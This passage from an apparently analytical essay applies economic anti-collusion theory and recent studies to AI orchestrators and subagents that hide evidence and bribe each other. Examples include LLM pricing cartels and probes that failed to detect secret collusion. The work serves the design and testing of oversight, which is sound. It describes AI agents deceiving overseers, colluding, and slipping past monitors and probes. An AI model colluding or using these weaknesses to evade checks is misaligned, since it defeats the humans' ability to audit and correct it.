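To save money, the human might send the second supervisor only some of the time, and only after the first has reported nothing. Kofman and Lawarrée show that a heavier punishment can't make up for the rarer checks if the supervisors expect each other to collude. Suppose a second supervisor follows in 20 percent of such cases and neither supervisor knows whether it is first or second. A supervisor that expects the other to take bribes has a one in six chance of being second and exposing a lie. With a reward of 60, refusing the bribe is worth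 only 10 on average, and the subagent can offer each supervisor up to 83. The punishment doesn't matter because neither supervisor expects the other to report it.

Always telling the second supervisor that it is second doesn't help either. It would then demand the full reward as a bribe, but the subagent can pay that as long as the reward is no larger than the stake. The first supervisor knows this, so it accepts a small bribe.

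Their solution is for the principal to tell the second supervisor its position only sometimes, and never to tell the agent whether it has done so. An informed second supervisor knows that the first one lied, so it can collect the reward for certain. Suppose the human sends a second supervisor half the time and informs half of those it sends. The reward is 90 and the punishment 220. A supervisor that doesn't know its position, and expects other uninformed supervisors to collude, reasons as follows:

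- It is probably first, with a chance of 80 percent. If so, there is a 25 percent chance that an informed supervisor follows and exposes it. Accepting a bribe therefore costs it 0.8 × 0.25 × 220 = 44 on average.
- It is second with a chance of 20 percent and could then earn 90 by telling the truth. Accepting a bribe gives up 0.2 × 90 = 18.

An uninformed supervisor therefore accepts only a bribe of at least 62 credits. The subagent would pay 1.25 bribes on average and keep its 100 credits only 75 percent of the time, so it can offer at most 75/1.25 = 60 credits per bribe without expecting a loss, and no deal takes place. Offering every supervisor 90 credits, to win over the informed ones as well, would cost 135 credits on average, more than the 100 the subagent is trying to keep.

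AI models suit some parts of this design better than people do. The human controls what each supervisor reads, so they can decide which supervisors learn their position. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the supervisors must not communicate and that repeated play makes collusion more likely. The human can address both concerns by giving the two supervisors no channel to each other and starting a fresh supervisor for every job. The punishment is harder to arrange, because a model that runs once has little to lose. It would have to come from a deposit or a training score.

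### Choosing a different model as the second supervisor

Copies of one model tend to share habits, so the human learns little when two of them agree. Using a different model as a check could help, depending on how it differs from the first.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that set prices for competing sellers. Most sellers used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, but some used Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that learns the value of each price by trial and error. The researchers made sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximize profit over a long or short period. They also varied how much of their competitors' past prices the sellers could see.

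| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (percent) |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22 |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10 |
| One model with more price data than the other | 7 |
| One patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8 |
| One patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2 |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21 |
| Three patient models | 36 |
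| Four patient models | 11 |
| Five patient models | 3 |

Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly changed the final price. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, set the price and the smaller one, with 14 billion, followed, though they took longer to settle on it. Using a smaller version of the orchestrator as a cheaper checker may therefore give the human little independence. Adding sellers didn't consistently weaken collusion either, since three sellers raised prices more than two did.

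The sellers were equals who gained from high prices in every round, and none of them reported on another. The results for patience also depend on future punishment, which is impossible when two supervisors meet only once. The finding on size is the most useful here because it shows that two models can differ greatly in capability and still coordinate. Cahyono's replacement tests showed that even a checker from another model family may not stay independent for long.

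### A direct line from the subagent

The subagent often knows before anyone else that a task was easy. The human could let it report this directly and treat it leniently if it does. Competition authorities use leniency to break up cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which the truck maker MAN revealed a price cartel to the European Commission and escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Other members received smaller reductions, depending on when and how much they cooperated.

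Suppose an orchestrator and a subagent agree to hide a log and split 100 credits evenly. If either reports the deal, both lose their 50 credits. The first to report faces no further penalty, and the other loses another 100. If both report, each has an even chance of being first.

| Choice | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 50 | −100 |
| Report, with immunity only | 0 | −50 |
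| Report, with immunity and a reward of 60 | 60 | −20 |

With immunity alone, each party does best by making the same choice as the other. If both expect silence, both stay silent. As with the second supervisor, no punishment, however heavy, deters them, because neither expects to suffer it. A reward of 60 makes reporting the better choice whatever the partner does.

Leniency still may not work for copies. Suppose the subagent treats its own choice as evidence of the orchestrator's and believes with probability *q* that the two will choose alike. It then expects 150*q* − 100 from silence and 60 − 80*q* from reporting, so it prefers silence when *q* is above about 0.7. Many decision theorists would reject this reasoning, but leniency can fail even if copies don't reason this way. If they share a habit of keeping quiet, neither will confess first.

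The reward also has to stay below the penalty that the human can collect. With a reward of 60 and a penalty of 100, the pair loses 40 by staging a deal and then reporting it. If the agent that gets reported has only 20 to lose, the pair gains 40 each time. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing in this way, or file false reports against competitors.

They also raise the problem that an AI model may take part in collusion without representing it as such. Such a model would not recognize that it had anything to confess. The human can partly avoid this by asking every subagent a specific question, such as whether the solution was already in the folder, instead of waiting for one to volunteer the information. Cahyono's colluding agents answered such a question truthfully.

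### Protecting the subagent that reports

An orchestrator that learns which subagent reported it can stop giving that subagent work. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses this threat in a model where an agent can retaliate against the monitor who reports on it. In the running example the roles are reversed, since the subagent reports on its supervisor, but the problem is the same. The more closely the principal's response follows the reports, the easier it is to infer who made them. The principal therefore has to weaken this connection by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes not acting on one.

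Suppose a subagent files a report in 20 percent of jobs. If the human investigates exactly those jobs, every investigation reveals that the subagent filed a report. If the human instead investigates half of the reported jobs and a random 20 percent of the others, only 38 percent of investigations follow a report. An investigation then no longer proves that the subagent reported, but half of the reports go uninvestigated. The random audits also catch deals that nobody reports.

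Asking all subagents the same question similarly protects one that reports collusion only if the orchestrator can't read the answers. The surrounding software therefore has to send the answers to the human without passing them through the orchestrator's context or a shared folder.

The human could also compensate a subagent that faces retaliation for reporting collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms. It guarantees revenue to the first seller that abandons a collusive price, but pays out only if the other sellers try to punish that seller. If the rule works, sellers return to competitive prices and the guarantee costs nothing. A human could similarly promise a reporting subagent a minimum amount of future work. This would help only if some part of the subagent lasts long enough to benefit.

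### Sanctions and rotation when agents can be copied

Idowu and colleagues propose penalties including lower scores, loss of tools or shared memory, and exclusion from future work. Exclusion requires the agent to have a persistent identity. A developer whose model is banned can change it slightly and present it as a new one, and nobody has agreed how large a change makes a new agent. This is a serious obstacle in a market where many companies supply subagents, but a smaller one when a single company runs the whole system, because its own software can record which weights, memory and instructions were in use.

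If an AI's memory is reset between jobs, it has no reason to fear losing future work, so the human can't rely on that threat to deter collusion. But the reset also ends any side deal that depends on later jobs, so the human may not need the threat.

A penalty applied during training can work even if the AI has no lasting identity, because it changes the behaviour of every later copy. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers lost points for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. That penalty relied on the trainer being able to see the prices, whereas only someone who has the log can see what an orchestrator omitted.

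Rotation also works differently for models. Public agencies rotate their inspectors so that none adopts the industry's point of view. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions, partners and the models that check them. But replacing an orchestrator with another copy that has the same notes doesn't help. And since a colluding agent can draw a new partner into the collusion, as Cahyono found, the human should replace both parties and clear the memory at the same time.

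### Several subagents under one supervisor

When several subagents work for the same orchestrator, the human can compare its reports on them. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) studies a supervisor with two agents who each choose whether to work or shirk. The principal sees only whether their joint output is high. With probability λ, the supervisor is competent and sees correctly what both agents did. Otherwise, it receives one of the four possible combinations of working and shirking at random. The supervisor can change its report on an agent only with that agent's help.

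To prevent collusion, the principal pays an agent for a good verdict and pays the supervisor the same amount for a bad one. The supervisor then gains nothing by selling a good verdict. But an incompetent supervisor will sometimes give a bad verdict to an agent who worked, so some of the money meant to encourage work goes to the supervisor by mistake.

Two bad verdicts together can reveal such a mistake. The contract gives each agent a reason to work if the other does. If it succeeds, both work, and a report that both shirked must be wrong. Che and colleagues therefore find it best to pay both agents as if both verdicts had been good.

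A simplified example with risk-neutral agents shows the saving. Working costs an agent 10 credits, and λ is 0.6. Output is always high if both agents work, and high half the time if one shirks. The principal pays only when output is high. If both agents work, each wrong combination of verdicts occurs 10 percent of the time.

| Contract | Wage for one agent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, wage for high output | 20 | 40 |
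| Wage for a good verdict, otherwise paid to the supervisor | 14.3 | 28.6 |
| Same, but two bad verdicts count as two good ones | 13.3 | 26.7 |

In the second row, an agent who works receives the wage 80 percent of the time and one who shirks receives it 10 percent of the time, so the wage has to be 10/0.7. In the third row, the figures are 90 and 15 percent, so the wage falls to 10/0.75. The principal pays two wages either way, so it does better to give them to the agents.

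The third contract has a weakness when both verdicts are bad, because the supervisor could change one agent's verdict to good and then collect the reward for condemning the other. Che and colleagues warn that a deal with one agent can harm the agent left out and weaken its reason to work. But collusion can also correct an error, as when the supervisor and both agents agree to change two wrong bad verdicts to good. Che and colleagues find that a contract that allows a certain type of collusion is best when the supervisor is moderately competent. The principal should prevent all collusion if the supervisor is very competent, and do without the supervisor if it is poor. With only one agent, allowing collusion has no benefit.

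The argument is risky to apply to AI subagents because it assumes that agents shirk alone. Two copies with the same brief may both skip the same check. If this happens in 10 percent of jobs and λ is 0.6, a double bad verdict has about a 44 percent chance of being correct before anyone sees the output. A human who dismissed these verdicts as errors would overlook the failures that copies are most likely to share. The argument would be safer with subagents from different model families.

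### A reward the subagent cannot see

With full transfer, a fixed reward has to equal the whole stake, so the human gains nothing from supervision. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) shows that a principal can do better by randomizing the supervisor's pay and hiding the amount from the agent.

Suppose the stake is 100 and the orchestrator has found the log. A fixed reward of 100 stops every deal and costs the human 100. Now suppose the human draws the reward evenly from 0 to 100 and shows it only to the orchestrator. If the subagent offers *x*, the orchestrator accepts whenever its reward is below *x*, which has a probability of *x*/100. The subagent keeps 100 − *x* if the offer succeeds, so it expects to gain

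(*x*/100) · (100 − *x*)

This is highest at *x* = 50. The subagent therefore offers 50, and the orchestrator accepts half the time. In that half, the human overspends by 100. In the other half, the reward lies between 50 and 100 and averages 75. The expected cost is

0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 75 = 87.5

The human saves 12.5 by accepting that half of the deals will succeed. A simpler lottery, in which the reward is either 0 or 51 with equal odds, saves more. The subagent can offer 51 and keep 49, or offer almost nothing and keep nearly 100 half the time, for an average of almost 50. It prefers the small offer, and the human's expected cost falls to 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 51 = 75.5.

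These savings disappear if the orchestrator can prove its reward to the subagent. In the even-draw example, an orchestrator with a reward of 80 can show it and ask for 81, which leaves both better off than disclosure would. Every orchestrator with a reward above 50 can do the same. The subagent then knows that an orchestrator without proof has a reward below 50, so an offer of 50 always succeeds. Every deal succeeds, and the human again loses 100. An unproved claim does much less harm, because an orchestrator with a low reward would also claim a high one to get a better offer.

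### Why random pay works better against wrongdoing

In Ortner and Chassang's model, an agent chooses whether to commit a crime, and a monitor who takes a bribe to destroy the evidence loses its wage if the principal finds out. Suppose the crime is worth 50 to the agent, prosecution would cost it 100, and the principal detects half of all false reports. To deter the crime, a fixed wage has to be 100, because the monitor then wants a bribe of at least 50 for a false report, which is all the agent gained from the crime.

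Paying half the monitors 100 and the rest nothing deters the crime just as well, at an average wage of 50. A bribe large enough to win over every monitor still uses up the whole gain. A tiny bribe wins over only the unpaid monitors, so the agent faces a 50 percent chance of losing 100. The best lottery has many wage levels and costs about 31 on average. The savings are larger than in the running example because the lottery prevents the crime altogether. Like rewards for evidence, secret rewards may therefore be more useful against careless work than against padded budgets.

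Ortner and Chassang compare the well-paid monitors to undercover inspectors. In New York, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors had to consider that any inspector might refuse a bribe.

A random wage isn't always better than a fixed one. Monitors may differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and because the agent can't see this, it is already unsure how large a bribe to offer. On the same budget, a random wage reduces crime more than a fixed wage if mild reluctance is more common than strong reluctance, and less if strong reluctance is more common. Nobody has measured how this reluctance varies across AI orchestrators, so a human can't yet tell which case applies.

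*Sweet Lemons* (Colin von Negenborn and Martin Pollrich, 2020) puts the agent in the position of a used-car buyer who, unlike the seller, doesn't know whether the car is any good. Suppose a trainer applies the same idea by telling only the orchestrator whether the subagent will lose 1,000 points or nothing if the orchestrator discloses. The penalty applies one time in ten, so the orchestrator's silence is worth 100 points to the subagent on average. The orchestrator receives 101 points for disclosure when the penalty applies and nothing otherwise. An offer below 101 points therefore secures silence only when there is no penalty, and an offer of 101 or more exceeds what silence is worth on average. The subagent makes no offer, and the trainer awards an average of only about 10 points per disclosure. The scheme needs a penalty far larger than the usual stake, and it fails if the orchestrator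 can show the subagent whether the penalty applies.

### Keeping a secret between two models

A secret reward affects an orchestrator's choice only if the orchestrator knows the amount. If a trainer draws a new reward for each job and reveals it afterwards, the orchestrator can learn only the average. If the draws are uniform from 0 to 100, the average is 50, and a subagent's offer slightly above 50 would succeed every time. The human has to put each amount into the orchestrator's context before the subagent can make an offer, and keep it out of anything the subagent can read.

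Text copied from a prompt isn't proof, since the orchestrator could have made it up, but a shared file written by the surrounding software could be proof. A subagent trained to trust its orchestrator might believe an unproved claim anyway, and if the orchestrator also tells its subagents the truth, they learn the secret. Honesty between models therefore weakens this design, although it is useful for ordinary work.

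The human also has to keep the promise to draw rewards at random, even though always announcing the lowest one would save money. Ortner and Chassang suggest removing this temptation by giving different monitors different wages within a fixed total budget. This also lets the human compare how often orchestrators disclose proof at each reward level, without knowing how many logs exist. If orchestrators disclose more at a higher level, all else equal, that is a reason to move rewards towards that level. Comparing total disclosures before and after a change of scheme can mislead, because a good scheme may also reduce the wrongdoing there is to report.

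### Telling agents that someone is watching

Random audits and second supervisors deter collusion only if the models take the threat into account. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested whether telling models that someone is watching is enough to deter them. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with 20 runs per condition. The paper measured extra profit on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (monopoly profit).

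| Instruction or rule | Extra profit | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 0.44 | ±0.14 |
| Same, and your behaviour will be monitored | 0.28 | ±0.18 |
| Same, and your thoughts will be monitored | 0.44 | ±0.23 |
| Same, and both will be monitored | 0.28 | ±0.15 |
| Maximize profit, with fines set by a "warden" model | 0.39 | ±0.22 |

Announcing that someone would watch the agents' behaviour may have helped a little, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Telling them that someone would read their thoughts made no difference on average. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered profits but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, so customers were worse off. The study found that such prompts worked better on GPT-5.4, so the limited ability of the original model may explain part of this.

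These results are compatible with the economics of audits. The announcement didn't mention a penalty, so a model that cared only about profit had no reason to respond to it. The warden's fines were only a few percent of profit, probably too little to outweigh the gains from collusion. The study does show that a human shouldn't count on just mentioning an audit to prevent collusion. An announcement to an orchestrator should state what the audit will check and what the penalty is for a hidden log.

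### Testing a detector before relying on it

A reliable detector would let the human send second supervisors to the most suspicious jobs. One approach uses a probe, a small program trained to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that published probes' seemingly near-perfect results at finding secret collusion had mostly measured something else.

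The researchers ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In the main experiments, some agents received a secret instruction to steer the group towards a particular decision. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen case of collusion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

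Earlier tests had scored discussions after the vote, when the result could reveal the answer. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the vote and detected nothing before it. The scores of language models acting as judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

The earlier tests had also compared agents told to collude with agents given no such instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the instruction and refused. A published probe did not distinguish the refusers from the colluders, scoring 0.46. Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers. Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model had read, because it had mostly detected the instruction rather than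 the decision to follow it.

A third error was to compare probes with monitors that read only the public discussion, without checking how much those monitors could detect. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the secret goal in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build that used only public positions caught just 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

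Some evidence of the decision itself did remain. The researchers gave agents the same instruction, let them choose whether to join, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe scored 0.73 even with the instruction removed. Used as a monitor, it caught 45 percent of attempts with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

A test of detectors for side deals would need similar controls. It should include orchestrators that refuse a request to leave out the log, and the detector should give its verdict before anyone compares the final report with the log. The test should also include deals that no prompt suggested, because when an orchestrator keeps quiet out of habit, there is no instruction for the detector to find. The committee agents were equals, so these figures may not carry over to a supervisor and its subagents.

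Even a weak detector could greatly reduce the number of audits needed to find a side deal. Suppose one job in 1,000 involves a side deal and a detector performs as well as the probe trained on agents' choices. In 100,000 jobs, it would raise about 1,044 alarms, and 45 would be real. Auditing the same number of jobs at random would find about one deal. Because 96 percent of the alarms would be false, the human shouldn't punish anyone based on an alarm alone, but an alarm is a good reason to send a second supervisor. Some audits should still be random, because the detector would miss the other 55 deals.
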